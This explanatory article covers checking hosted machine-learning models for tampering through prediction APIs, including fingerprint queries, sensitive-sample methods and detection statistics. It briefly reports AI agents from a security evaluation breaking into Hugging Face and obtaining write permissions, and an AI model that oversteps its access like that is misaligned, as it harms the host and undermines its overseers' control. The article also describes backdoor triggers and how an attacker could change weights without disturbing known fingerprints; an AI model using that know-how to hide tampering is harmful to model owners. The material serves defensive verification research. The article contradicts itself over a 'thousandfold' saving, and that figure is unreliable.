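# Checking a hosted machine-learning model for tampering through its prediction API

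## What does it mean to verify a hosted model through its prediction API?

Black-box integrity verification checks whether a machine-learning model on someone else's servers is still the model it is supposed to be. The person checking cannot open the model file, so they send inputs and compare the outputs with ones they already trust. The need arose with cloud services that run models for other people, such as those sold by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer uploads a finished model, the service sets up a prediction API (a network address that accepts inputs and returns predictions), and the customer pays by the query. After the upload, the customer cannot directly inspect the file that produces the predictions.

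The verifier sends the checking queries and may be the model's owner, a paying customer or an auditor. The provider hosts the model and controls what the API returns. The original model is the one that should be running behind the API, and the deployed model is the one actually running there.

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), one of the earliest proposals for checking a hosted model through its prediction API, simulates an attack on a traffic-sign classifier that its owner has put in the cloud. The classifier was a seven-layer neural network for GTSRB, a public collection of German road-sign photographs, and its accuracy was 95.6%. Further training on malicious examples made it misread 98.6% of stop signs. Such an attack aims to leave the other signs unaffected, so an owner who tested the cloud copy with only speed-limit and no-entry signs would probably notice nothing.

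A network's weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an image into an output. For each image, the network computes a probability for every class, say 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "speed limit 60" and the remaining 0.04 spread across the other classes. The top-1 label is the class with the highest probability. A small change to the weights usually shifts the probabilities a little, but the label changes only if another class becomes the most probable.

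Labels change most easily for inputs along the decision boundary, which *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) defines as the set of inputs for which at least two classes tie for the highest probability. For example, a traffic-sign model might output "stop" on one side of the boundary and "speed limit 60" on the other. When the weights change, the boundary moves, and every input it passes over gets a new label. Le Merrer and Trédan illustrate this with a toy network that sorts dots into two colours. They shifted the first layer's weights by 0.1, which moved the boundary slightly and left some dots on the wrong side. A verifier who receives only labels can detect a change in the model only by finding inputs whose labels have changed.

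### Why a file hash does not settle the matter

The standard way to check an ordinary file for changes is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The owner could hash the original model, ask the provider for the hash of the deployed one, and compare the two. If the provider is honest and the machines are sound, this catches a change to even a single weight.

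But the provider computes the hash, and nothing ties the hashed file to the program that answers the queries. He and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can keep the original file, report its hash, even return the file on request, and serve something else. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, likewise note that such a provider could give a fake hash. Hashing can also be too strict. Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, observe that an edited comment in a file should not count as a change to the model, though it would alter the hash.

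A fingerprint check goes after the behaviour. It runs as follows:

1. The owner uses the original model to find a small set of inputs, v₁ to vₙ, whose outputs are likely to change if the weights do.
2. The owner runs these inputs through the original model f and stores each one with its output, as pairs (vᵢ, f(vᵢ)). These pairs are the fingerprints.
3. Later, the verifier sends the same inputs to the API and receives f′(vᵢ), the answers of the deployed model.
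4. The verifier compares the two sets of answers.

If the original model always gives the same label to the same input, one mismatch shows that something has changed. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that false alarms cannot occur under that assumption, because the owner recorded the correct labels before deployment. The assumption may not always hold, though, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently, which might flip the label of an input that sits almost exactly on a boundary.

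A full set of matches is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Two models can have different weights but the same decision boundaries, in which case no label-only query can distinguish them. More often, the boundaries are different but the chosen inputs miss the regions where they differ. A clean result therefore gives the verifier some confidence, which grows with the number of queries. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) draws the same contrast for language models between a hash, which is stable by construction, and a behavioural fingerprint, which identifies a model only with some probability but needs no cooperation from the provider.

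Sending a batch of ordinary photographs can miss tampering, because many changes to a model barely affect its predictions on them. One compression method cited by He and colleagues shrank an image classifier called VGG-16 by a factor of 49 and reduced its accuracy by 0.33%. Le Merrer and Trédan examined a face-recognition model with a hidden malicious behaviour, and its average accuracy on the original test data had fallen by only 2.35%.

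### What can happen to the weights

Tampering here means any unauthorised change to the weights, whatever the motive. Le Merrer and Trédan define an attack in nearly the same way, as any action on the weights by someone other than the model's creator or operator. For a hosted model, the definition can't exempt the operator, because the provider operates the model and is one of the suspects.

A backdoor, or trojan, makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, which the attacker chooses and the owner does not know. Gao and colleagues describe the best-known example, BadNets, in which a special mark added to a picture of a stop sign led the network to classify it confidently as a speed limit. In an example from He and colleagues, a face-recognition model identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as "A. J. Buckley", which would let an intruder past a face-operated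 lock.

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker trains the model on malicious examples so that it gets a whole class or a chosen set of inputs wrong, as with the stop signs above. If there are only a few dozen types of sign, the owner could find the damage by testing each one. Finding it this way is hard when the target is a few particular faces, and almost hopeless when the model has a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

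Fine-tuning (further training on new data) is the usual way to install either of these. It is also a common engineering technique, and a provider might fine-tune a model to improve it, or send queries to a variant tuned for another purpose.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Pruning sets the weights that seem to matter least, typically the smallest, to zero. Both can reduce the memory and computation a model needs. This lowers hardware costs, so the provider, who pays them, is the obvious party to apply either method without asking.

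A bit flip changes a single stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. One flip in the wrong position can turn a tiny weight into an enormous one. An attacker can induce flips by exploiting weaknesses in memory hardware, and faulty memory also causes them by accident.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) builds its test models from these same six families, but restricts fine-tuning to the network's last layer. A provider can also replace the model entirely, which is the main worry for language models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who pays for Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, and gets answers from the 70-billion-weight version.

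### Three suspects

The owner of the traffic-sign model may find a mismatch and still not know who caused it. It could be an outside intruder, a careless provider or a dishonest provider, and each can interfere with different amounts of the check.

According to Wang and colleagues, an intruder can alter a model during upload, in storage or after deployment. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a large platform for hosting models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. The company later found that the agents had obtained write permissions but had made no unauthorised commits (recorded changes to a repository), according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Anyone who had downloaded a public model before the break-in could compare their copy with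 the hosted files, but a customer who can only query a model must either take the host's word or test the model's behaviour.

Carelessness can look much like tampering from outside. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained of worse answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem first looked like normal variation but came from three separate bugs in a service that runs on three hardware platforms. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Infrastructure bugs are not strictly tampering, since they can spoil the answers while leaving the model's weights intact.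 A fingerprint check compares only answers, so it cannot distinguish such bugs from tampering.

A dishonest provider knowingly changes the model and hides the change. The best evidence that customers do not always get the model they paid for comes from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass queries on to well-known language models, often at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. Of 24 endpoints (individual models on sale at a given service), 11 failed a test that infers a model's identity from its replies, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official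 API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch does not establish the operator's intent. A reseller's own supplier may have cheated, for example.

The dishonest provider differs from the intruder and the careless provider in its control over the answers. In the threat model of Hoque and colleagues, the provider can inspect each incoming query, decide how to process it, choose the label to return and keep a copy of the original model to consult. An intruder who swaps a file in storage and leaves can do none of this, so the verifier receives whatever the altered model computes. An intruder who takes over the serving software can do all of it and is, for the verifier's purposes, a dishonest provider. A careless provider could also intercept queries but has no reason to. A clean result is therefore decent evidence against intrusion and carelessness, but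 it is evidence against a dishonest provider only to the extent that the provider cannot tell checking queries from ordinary ones.

### What the API returns

How much the verifier can learn from one query depends on what the API returns. He et al. distinguish three forms of output for classifiers. With label-only access, the API returns only the top class, such as "stop" for a picture of a stop sign. With top-k labels, it returns the k most likely classes, perhaps "stop, speed limit 60, yield", so the verifier can also detect a swap further down the list. With full probabilities, the verifier can see 0.90 fall to 0.89, a shift that light quantization might cause and that the label alone would not show.

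Most of the methods for image classifiers assume label-only access. This is the hardest of the three cases, but a method that needs only labels works with almost any prediction API. Le Merrer and Trédan note that attackers have used probabilities to steal models, so owners have a reason to withhold them.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The simplest APIs return only the sampled text. Some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities behind the tokens, which are far more informative. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven providers in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, three others for the top five, and two for a single token. The remaining four, including Anthropic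 and Amazon's Bedrock, returned none.

Providers can remove features from their prediction APIs. Several removed or restricted logit bias, a setting that lets the caller make chosen tokens more or less likely, after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct the full set of scores behind each token. *API-TAIL* (2026), a recent method for detecting substituted language models, therefore assumes only that the auditor receives text. It does not assume that the endpoint applies the sampling settings in the request.

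A language model that samples its text can answer the same prompt in two different ways, so one differing reply does not prove tampering. Cai and colleagues define the provider as honest if P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x in use, where P_actual(y|x) is the probability that the deployed model gives reply y and P_spec(y|x) is the probability under the advertised model. The verifier has to judge this from samples, and so can raise a false alarm. Unlike the traffic-sign owner, many customers of language models also have no copy of the original model to compare with, so they have to rely on stored answers or an endpoint they trust.

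### Fingerprints that should break and fingerprints that should last

Researchers also use the word "fingerprint" for a tool that identifies stolen copies of a model. Suppose a thief copies the traffic-sign model and sells access to it under another name. The owner wants to recognise the copy even if the thief has fine-tuned or compressed it, so an ownership fingerprint must still match after changes that an integrity fingerprint is meant to detect.

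*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) describes the classic method for detecting a pirated model. The owner picks inputs near the decision boundary, sends them to the suspect's API and treats the suspect model as probably pirated if it gives the same labels as the original on most of them. The owner expects a few disagreements even from a pirated copy, whereas in an integrity check a single disagreement signals tampering.

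This affects where the inputs should lie. Cao and colleagues avoid points far from the decision boundary, because unrelated classifiers label those alike, and points exactly on it, because their labels do not survive compression or further training. An integrity verifier looks for those fragile points on the boundary. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer ownership method, starts with inputs in a region that two tamper-detection methods already use, where the boundaries between many classes meet. It then moves each input towards one class, giving that class a large enough lead to withstand modest changes to the weights.

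Cao and colleagues reserve the term "watermark" for a mark that the owner embeds by altering the training, which can reduce accuracy, whereas a fingerprint is derived from a finished model and does not affect its accuracy. Gao and colleagues use "watermark" more loosely and classify integrity fingerprints as "fragile watermarks", so the same methods appear in the literature under both names. They also describe a "semi-fragile" design that tolerates light operations such as pruning and reacts only to malicious changes such as backdoors. This would suit an owner who has agreed to let the provider compress the model, although they note that it is hard to tune such a method to separate harmless changes from harmful ones in every situation.

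## How many queries does a check need?

The number of queries a check needs depends mostly on the flip rate, the probability that the tampered model labels an input differently from the original. Le Merrer and Trédan worked out the relation in *TamperNN*, an early statement of the problem. They started by defining what it means for two models to differ when a verifier sees only their labels.

Two models M and M′ are distinguishable if M(x) ≠ M′(x) for at least one input x, where M(x) is the label that M returns. This definition doesn't depend on the weights. For example, doubling every weight and bias in a classifier's last layer makes its probabilities more extreme but doesn't change the most probable class for any input, so the original and modified models are not distinguishable.

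A verifier would have to try every possible input to prove by testing alone that two models are indistinguishable. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and about 10^1888 such images are possible. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore use a weaker notion, in which models M and M′ are indistinguishable on a chosen set of inputs α if M(x) = M′(x) for every x in α. A check that finds no mismatch shows only that the models are indistinguishable on α, the few inputs the verifier sent. The verifier wants a small α on which a tampered model is unlikely to match the original.

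### From one query to many

Suppose that a particular act of tampering flips the label of each input with probability p. A single query then misses the tampering with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, all s of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^s, so the detection probability, the chance that at least one query reveals the tampering, is

c = 1 − (1 − p)^s.

To find the number of queries for a desired c, rearrange this to (1 − p)^s = 1 − c and take logarithms:

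s = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

Le Merrer and Trédan work an example with c = 0.99. The formula gives 6.64 queries for p = 0.5 and 458.2 for p = 0.01, which they round down to 6 and 458. Six queries reach a detection probability of only 98.4%, so the check needs 7. For p = 0.01, it needs 459. The table gives the number of queries for other values.

| Flip rate p | c = 95% | c = 99% | c = 99.9% |
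|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only a little over twice as many queries. But when the flip rate p is small, a check at 99% confidence needs about 4.6/p queries, so an input that is ten times less likely to flip needs ten times as many. The formula does not include the size of the model, so a network with a billion weights needs no more queries than one with a thousand if the flip rate is the same.

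Auditors of cloud storage use the same arithmetic. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues consider a client who wants to check that a storage company still has a file, without downloading it. If the company has corrupted 1% of the file's 10,000 blocks, the client has a more than 99% chance of detecting this by asking for proof of 460 random blocks. Here p is the fraction of blocks corrupted, because the client can sample the blocks directly. Checking a model is harder because the verifier cannot sample its weights, and how often a changed weight changes a label depends on the inputs.

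### When the flips are correlated

The formula is exact for one fixed tampered model and inputs drawn independently from the same pool. In practice, the verifier does not know which tampering to expect, and p is usually an average over many modified models, which can make the formula much too optimistic.

In an extreme case, half of all possible modifications flip every fingerprint and the other half flip none. The average flip rate is 0.5, so the formula gives a 99.2% chance of detection after seven queries, but the true chance is 50% however many queries are sent. Less extreme variation in flip rates also makes the formula overestimate detection, but by less. The first few queries catch the modifications that flip many labels. Those that remain undetected mostly have low flip rates, so more queries of the same kind are slow to reveal them. Sending the same image twice to a deterministic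 model wastes a query, because the model returns the same answer.

A verifier can also choose inputs so that each detects changes the others miss. *VerIDeep* (He et al.) tested both this approach and random selection. On its traffic-sign model, one optimised input picked at random revealed the attack on stop signs about 73% of the time. If inputs missed the attack independently, two would reveal it 92.5% of the time. The measured rate was 92.9%, so independence was a good approximation there.

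A neuron, one of the units that make up a network's layers, may output zero for some images. Small changes to the weights leading out of that neuron don't affect the answers for those images, so a check that uses only those images will miss the changes. Zecheng He and colleagues therefore pick images one at a time, always taking the one that activates the most neurons not already activated by earlier picks. In their face-recognition example, ten images chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

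When an image classifier's weights were compressed from 32 bits to 8, one selected input caught the change 50.3% of the time, two caught it 84.7% of the time and three 95.2%. Independent inputs that each caught it 50.3% of the time would have reached only 75.3% with two and 87.7% with three, and it would have taken five to pass 95%.

### False alarms and clean results

A check can raise an alarm over an untouched model (a false positive) or pass a tampered one (a false negative). A deterministic model rules out false positives even where the stored label is wrong. If the original model classifies a yield sign as a stop sign, for example, an untouched copy will do the same. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, the published version of the *VerIDeep* work, lists "guaranteed zero false-positives" among the method's advantages. A legitimate update also sets off the alarm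 because the check cannot distinguish it from an attack, so the owner has to make new fingerprints each time the model changes.

The guarantee holds only as long as the hardware and software round numbers in the same way. The order in which a processor adds the terms of a long sum can change the total, though normally by far too little to affect a label. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) looked for exceptions in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*. They pushed images towards the decision boundary, aiming for a gap of about one part in a hundred million between the two leading probabilities, and ran them on different types of processor with identical weights. Of 100 such images per dataset, the label changed for 48 handwritten digits, 12 pictures of clothing and 3 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

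*iNNformant* (2021), a follow-up by the same three researchers, gives an example in which a model classified one image as a "shirt" with a probability of 50.00011% on an AMD processor, and as a "coat" on two older Intel processors. The model's answers were always the same on one type of processor but could differ between types.

Graphics processors, which run most large models, have the same problem. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a medical image classifier running on one graphics processor with the same classifier split across two or four. For 21% to 27% of the starting images, they found a slightly altered version that the single processor labelled correctly and the group did not. They note that the rounding is harmless when the top class scores well above the others.

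These researchers all searched for disagreements, so their percentages do not give the false-alarm rate of a typical fingerprint. But a verifier who looks for the most sensitive inputs gets closer to the inputs where such disagreements occur. Before storing each fingerprint, the owner can test it on several kinds of hardware and discard it if the scores of its top two classes differ by less than the rounding error.

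Another precaution is to wait for more than one mismatch before raising the alarm. Hoque and colleagues give the rule for a fixed modified model and independently chosen inputs. The number of mismatches X follows a binomial distribution, the one that describes how many heads come up in repeated tosses of a biased coin. To see at least m mismatches with probability 1 − δ, the verifier needs the smallest n for which Pr[X ≥ m] ≥ 1 − δ. Asking for two mismatches at 99% raises the cost from 7 queries to 11 when p = 0.5, and from 459 to 662 when p = 0.01. This protects against a stray flip, but a move to new hardware might flip several fingerprints at once. (Language models that sample their replies need a different kind of test.)

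A check can miss tampering however stable the hardware is, but the verifier can estimate an upper limit on how often predictions have changed. If 300 independently drawn inputs all match, the verifier can be 95% confident that predictions have changed for less than about 1% of inputs of that kind. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of queries, provided they all match. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of inputs, such as pictures containing a backdoor's trigger.

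A detection probability of 99% means that the check would catch a given kind of tampering 99 times in 100. The chance that the model is intact after a clean result also depends on how likely tampering was beforehand, so it need not be 99%. If the owner thought there was a 10% chance of this kind of tampering, a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. If the owner thought the chance was 50%, it falls to about 1%. If the tampering is of a kind that flips none of the fingerprints, a clean result should not change the owner's estimate.

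### Ordinary images against chosen ones

Everything now depends on how large a flip rate the verifier can get. Le Merrer and Trédan compared four ways of choosing inputs:

- SM, the baseline, takes random images from the test set.
- GRID generates artificial inputs spread over the range of values that the network accepts. They need not look like digits.
- WGHT makes small random changes to the weights of a private copy of the model and keeps the inputs whose labels change.
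- BADV starts with an ordinary image and alters its pixels until it lies near the decision boundary. It borrows the technique from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has subtly altered to fool a classifier.

The tests used MNIST, three types of neural network and five types of tampering, including trojans, fine-tuning and compression. One compression method, weight flooring, prunes a network by zeroing every weight whose size is below a threshold. It changed the labels of fewer than 2% of the ordinary test images but up to 79% of the BADV inputs. By the formula, detecting it with 99% probability would take at least 228 ordinary images, or as few as 3 BADV inputs.

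Trojaning a network changed its answers on 5% of the ordinary images and 46% of the GRID inputs, so a check needs 90 queries with ordinary images and 8 with GRID inputs. The GRID inputs, which are artificial patterns, probably worked better because an attacker who plants a trojan tries to preserve the network's answers on real digits and has no particular reason to preserve them on anything else.

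MNIST is an easy dataset, and the networks used for it are small, so Le Merrer and Trédan also tested five large image classifiers (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet, MobileNet and DenseNet) on photographs of faces. They found that they could detect tampering efficiently there too. This test was useful because the formula does not depend on network size, but the flip rate might have fallen sharply in larger networks.

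Other researchers have found similarly low detection rates with ordinary inputs. He and colleagues detected the stop-sign attack only 10.6% of the time with two ordinary images. *PublicCheck*, by Wang and colleagues, reports detection rates of 10% to 20% with randomly selected images against three backdoor and poisoning attacks. The paper's own check, one of several later methods that use inputs near decision boundaries, takes about five queries instead.

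In the widest recent comparison, Hoque and colleagues pooled results from 270 modified models. Predictions changed for 7.1% of ordinary inputs and for 49.4% of inputs from the most sensitive of five methods. At those rates, a 99% chance of detecting tampering requires 63 ordinary inputs or 7 from the most sensitive method. Both numbers are probably too low, because the rates are averages over very different kinds of tampering, which raises the correlation problem described above. Both numbers also assume that the provider does not treat the checking queries differently from other queries.

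*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* gives an upper figure of a thousandfold saving, far more than the ninefold saving. The two figures are compatible because the saving depends on how rarely the tampering affects ordinary inputs. Careless compression may change enough ordinary labels for a few dozen test photographs to expose it. A well-made backdoor may change almost none, in which case chosen inputs save far more queries.

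### Changes too small to catch

Le Merrer and Trédan also tested when their method stops working. They lowered the flooring threshold so that fewer and smaller weights were set to zero. At thresholds of about 0.003 and 0.004, the changes were so slight that they either went undetected by the stored inputs or did not affect the measured accuracy. If every stored input keeps its label, those inputs cannot distinguish the floored model from the original, even though the weights differ. Repeating the same queries will not help, and the verifier would have to find new inputs whose labels do change.

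How much this matters depends on who made the change. If a provider zeroes some tiny weights and almost no labels change, the customer loses very little. But an attacker who wants a face-recognition lock to accept one particular face also needs to change very few labels, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases. For the equivalent problem in storage audits, Ateniese and colleagues point out that spot checks will not find a single corrupted byte, so they store the file with enough redundancy to repair small losses and use spot checks to catch large ones. A verifier with only a prediction API cannot repair the deployed model, so it has to look for inputs whose predictions are sensitive to smaller changes in the model.

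## How are inputs found that react to small changes in the weights?

An owner with a private copy of the model can search for sensitive inputs by trial and error. The WGHT method does this, but it finds only inputs that already happen to be sensitive. The owner can instead make sensitive inputs by calculating how much a small change in the weights would change the output, then adjusting an image's pixels to increase that effect. The *VerIDeep* preprint, by He and colleagues, introduced this approach as Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting. MiSentry, a 2024 method, replaces the calculation with a collection of modified models and adjusts the image until their predictions differ from the original model's.

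### Following the gradient

Write the model as f(W, x), where x is the input, W is the list of weights under consideration, and the output is a list of class probabilities f₁ to fᵣ. Tampering changes W to W + Δw. The ideal fingerprint is the x that maximises

‖f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared changes in the class probabilities. The owner can't compute this because they don't know Δw.

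He and colleagues therefore use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent. For a small change,

fᵢ(W + Δw, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + gᵢ · Δw.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of fᵢ with respect to the weights. It contains one number per weight, the rate at which the probability of class i rises as that weight rises. The dot product gᵢ · Δw multiplies each of these rates by the change in its weight and adds up the results. The longer the gradient, the further the probability can move for a change of a given size. The method drops the unknown Δw and maximises the total squared length of the gradients:

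S(x) = ‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gᵣ‖².

S depends only on the original model and the image, so the owner can compute it before uploading anything. (Hu, Bai and colleagues, in *RESF*, use a first-order approximation for language models too.)

For a linear score with two weights, w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to w is x, so S = x₁² + x₂². The input (3, 4) has an S of 25, and (6, 8) has an S of 100. Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the first score by 0.7 and the second by 1.4. Larger inputs are more sensitive because each weight multiplies a larger number.

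In their simplest experiment, He and colleagues used a one-layer network to recognise faces from the AT&T collection, and the optimised images came out brighter than the originals. They attribute this to many pixels reaching the maximum value of 255, where the method cuts them off. The linear example probably explains why the pixel values rose.

The search for a fingerprint works like this:

1. Start with a natural image, such as a photograph from the test set.
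2. Compute the gradient of S with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which small changes to the image raise S fastest.
3. Move the pixels a small step in that direction.
4. Reset any pixel above 255 to 255 and any pixel below 0 to 0.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image differs from the starting photograph by more than a set limit, or for at most 1,000 rounds.

This procedure is called projected gradient ascent, and step 4 is the projection. Step 2 differentiates a quantity that already consists of derivatives, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. The experiments include only the last layer's weights in W, which makes the calculation much simpler. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, the conference version of the work, reports an average of 3.2 seconds per image on a single graphics card.

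The limit in step 5 keeps the image looking natural, so that the provider doesn't notice it. When He and colleagues removed the limit, S rose and then levelled off, while the image kept getting less like the photograph.

A sensitive sample is an input chosen so that the model's answer will change if the model is changed, whether or not the original answer was right. A similar search produces adversarial examples, which are meant to make an unchanged model give a wrong answer.

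He and colleagues tried adding noise to face photographs, rotating them and distorting them. The altered photographs revealed a trojan more often than untouched ones did, but less often than the optimised images.

### What the gradient misses

The weak step in the derivation is dropping Δw. The first-order effect of a change depends on its direction as well as on the length of the gradient:

(g · Δw)² = ‖g‖² ‖Δw‖² cos²θ,

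where θ is the angle between g and Δw. If every weight changes independently and at random, with mean zero and variance σ², the average of (g · Δw)² is σ²‖g‖². So S correctly ranks inputs by their average reaction to random changes, but it can mislead about any particular change. In the linear example, suppose an attacker adds 0.4 to the first weight and subtracts 0.3 from the second. The score of (3, 4) stays the same, because 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0. The input (1, 0) has an S of only 1, yet its score rises by 0.4.

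In the experiment closest to the theory, He and colleagues added random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to some of the weights in the one-layer face model. They detected more than 95% of the modified models when the noise affected 1% of the weights. Noise of that size is probably large compared with the trained weights, so the experiment doesn't test subtle changes. Real tampering also differs from random noise. Fine-tuning, for example, moves the weights in whichever direction reduces the error on the new training data.

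The owner has to keep the fingerprints secret, because an attacker who knew them could change the weights without changing the model's outputs on them. For example, the last layer of VGG-Face, the paper's larger face-recognition model, takes its input from 4,096 neurons. Ten fingerprint images produce only ten patterns of activity in those neurons, so there are at least 4,086 independent directions in which the attacker can change the weights for one class without altering its score on any of the ten images.

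Knowing only the method helps the attacker less. In a test in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, the attacker generated their own sensitive samples and fine-tuned the poisoned traffic-sign model on them, hoping to make it less sensitive to the owner's samples. The extra training instead moved the model even further from the original, which reduced the chance that a single query missed the stop-sign attack from 12.3% to 4.8%.

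S also measures movement in the probabilities, whereas a verifier with label-only access sees a change only if another class comes out on top. Take a classifier with two classes whose last layer ends in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. For the weights of that layer,

S = 4p²(1 − p)²‖h‖²,

where p is the probability of the top class and h is the list of numbers entering the layer. At a given ‖h‖, S is highest when p = 0.5, so maximising S tends to push an image towards a tie, where labels flip easily. But a large h can outweigh this:

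- Image A has p = 0.90 and ‖h‖ = 3, which gives an S of 0.29. Its label flips if the gap between the two scores shrinks by 2.20.
- Image B has p = 0.51 and ‖h‖ = 1, which gives an S of 0.25. Its label flips if the gap shrinks by 0.04.

A's scores change three times as much as B's when the weights change by the same amount in the most effective direction, but A's gap is 55 times as wide. Flipping A's label therefore takes a weight change about 18 times as large. This makes B a much better fingerprint when the API returns only labels, even though A has the higher S.

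The implementation can make this problem worse. Hoque and colleagues, who adapted the released code, describe its objective as based on the log-probabilities of a fixed set of classes. An increase in a class's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 raises its logarithm by 0.69, as much as an increase from 0.4 to 0.8, but is very unlikely to change the top label.

Another limitation is that He and colleagues used only the last layer's weights because, they write, every existing attack had to modify that layer. That assumption is no longer safe, since CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, the test code released with the MiSentry paper, includes fine-tuning with the last layers frozen. A fingerprint may still react to this, because altering the earlier layers changes the last layer's inputs, but S doesn't measure that reaction.

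### Neurons that hide changes

When a neuron outputs zero for an image, changes to the weights leading out of it stay hidden. Zeros are common because many image classifiers pass the total arriving at each neuron through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. He and colleagues use the chain rule to show why small changes stay hidden. If a neuron outputs α and a weight w connects it to a neuron u in the next layer, then

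∂f/∂w = (∂f/∂u) × α.

If α is zero, so is the derivative, and even large changes to w don't show. The connection contributes w × 0 to the next layer, so an attacker could replace w with a million without changing the answer for that image.

This matters for trojans, which can rely on a few neurons that the trigger strongly excites. The attacker's retraining strengthens the connections from those neurons to the chosen label, and an image that leaves the neurons at zero can't reveal the stronger connections. But the retraining also readjusts other weights to keep the model's normal answers unchanged, as Docena, Wahl and colleagues explain in *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021), so the image may still expose the attack.

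He and colleagues call their image-by-image selection procedure Maximum Active-Neuron Cover (MANC). It chooses from a pool of sensitive samples. Finding the set of a given size that activates the most neurons is an NP-hard problem, which means no known method solves it efficiently in every case. By a standard theorem, picking one image at a time in this way covers at least 63% as many neurons as the best possible set of the same size.

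MANC helps even when the verifier sends only one query. Its first choice revealed the stop-sign attack 87.7% of the time, about 15 percentage points more often than a random sensitive sample, probably because an image that activates more neurons exposes more of the weights. In the face-recognition example, ten images left 800 neurons inactive, so they can miss changes to those neurons' connections. This hardly matters for detecting quantization, which changes nearly every weight, but a single bit flip could affect one of those connections.

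The conference version also counts the queries needed to reduce the chance of missing an attack to one in a hundred million. For an attack that made the model read stop signs as "speed limit 100", this took 309 ordinary images, 11 randomly chosen sensitive samples or 3 chosen by MANC. The 103-fold reduction from ordinary images to MANC samples is the largest in the paper. The thousandfold reduction given earlier is wrong. For 8-bit compression, MANC reduced the number of queries by a factor of only 10 to 16, because each optimised image was less likely to detect the change.

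These probabilities come from repeatedly choosing new images, apparently to test a single tampered model for each type of attack. The chance that a new attacker goes undetected could therefore be far higher than one in a hundred million.

### What richer outputs add

So far the verifier has seen only the top label, but He and colleagues also tested their fingerprints with other forms of output. The table shows how often a single query chosen by MANC revealed each kind of tampering.

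| What the verifier compares | Trojan in VGG-Face | Stop-sign attack | 8-bit compression on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 94.1% | 87.7% | 50.3% |
| Top three labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of the top label, to two decimals | 99.6% | 88.8% | 49.8% |
| All probabilities, to one decimal | 99.8% | 88.8% | 54.1% |
| All probabilities, to two decimals | 100% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

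With only the top label, three queries detected the trojan in every trial, and ten detected the compression in 99.96% of trials. In the conference version, where the queries were chosen from a pool of 500 images instead of 100, eight queries detected the compression at the same rate.

The top three labels did so well because a ranking can change in more ways than a single label. For instance, both models might label a picture "frog" with high confidence, but one might rank "cat" second while the other ranks "deer" second.

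Three labels revealed more than all the probabilities because the probabilities were rounded. Exact probabilities would be at least as informative as the labels, since they include the ranking. But if the second and third classes have probabilities of 0.004 and 0.003, both round to 0.00, and the verifier can't see them swap places.

With two queries, comparing the top label's probability revealed the compression 69.9% of the time, while comparing the label alone revealed it 84.7% of the time. He et al. explain that most of these probabilities rounded to 100%. But a verifier who compares both the label and its probability can't do worse than one who compares only the label, so the probability test presumably ignored the label. In practice, a verifier should compare everything the API returns.

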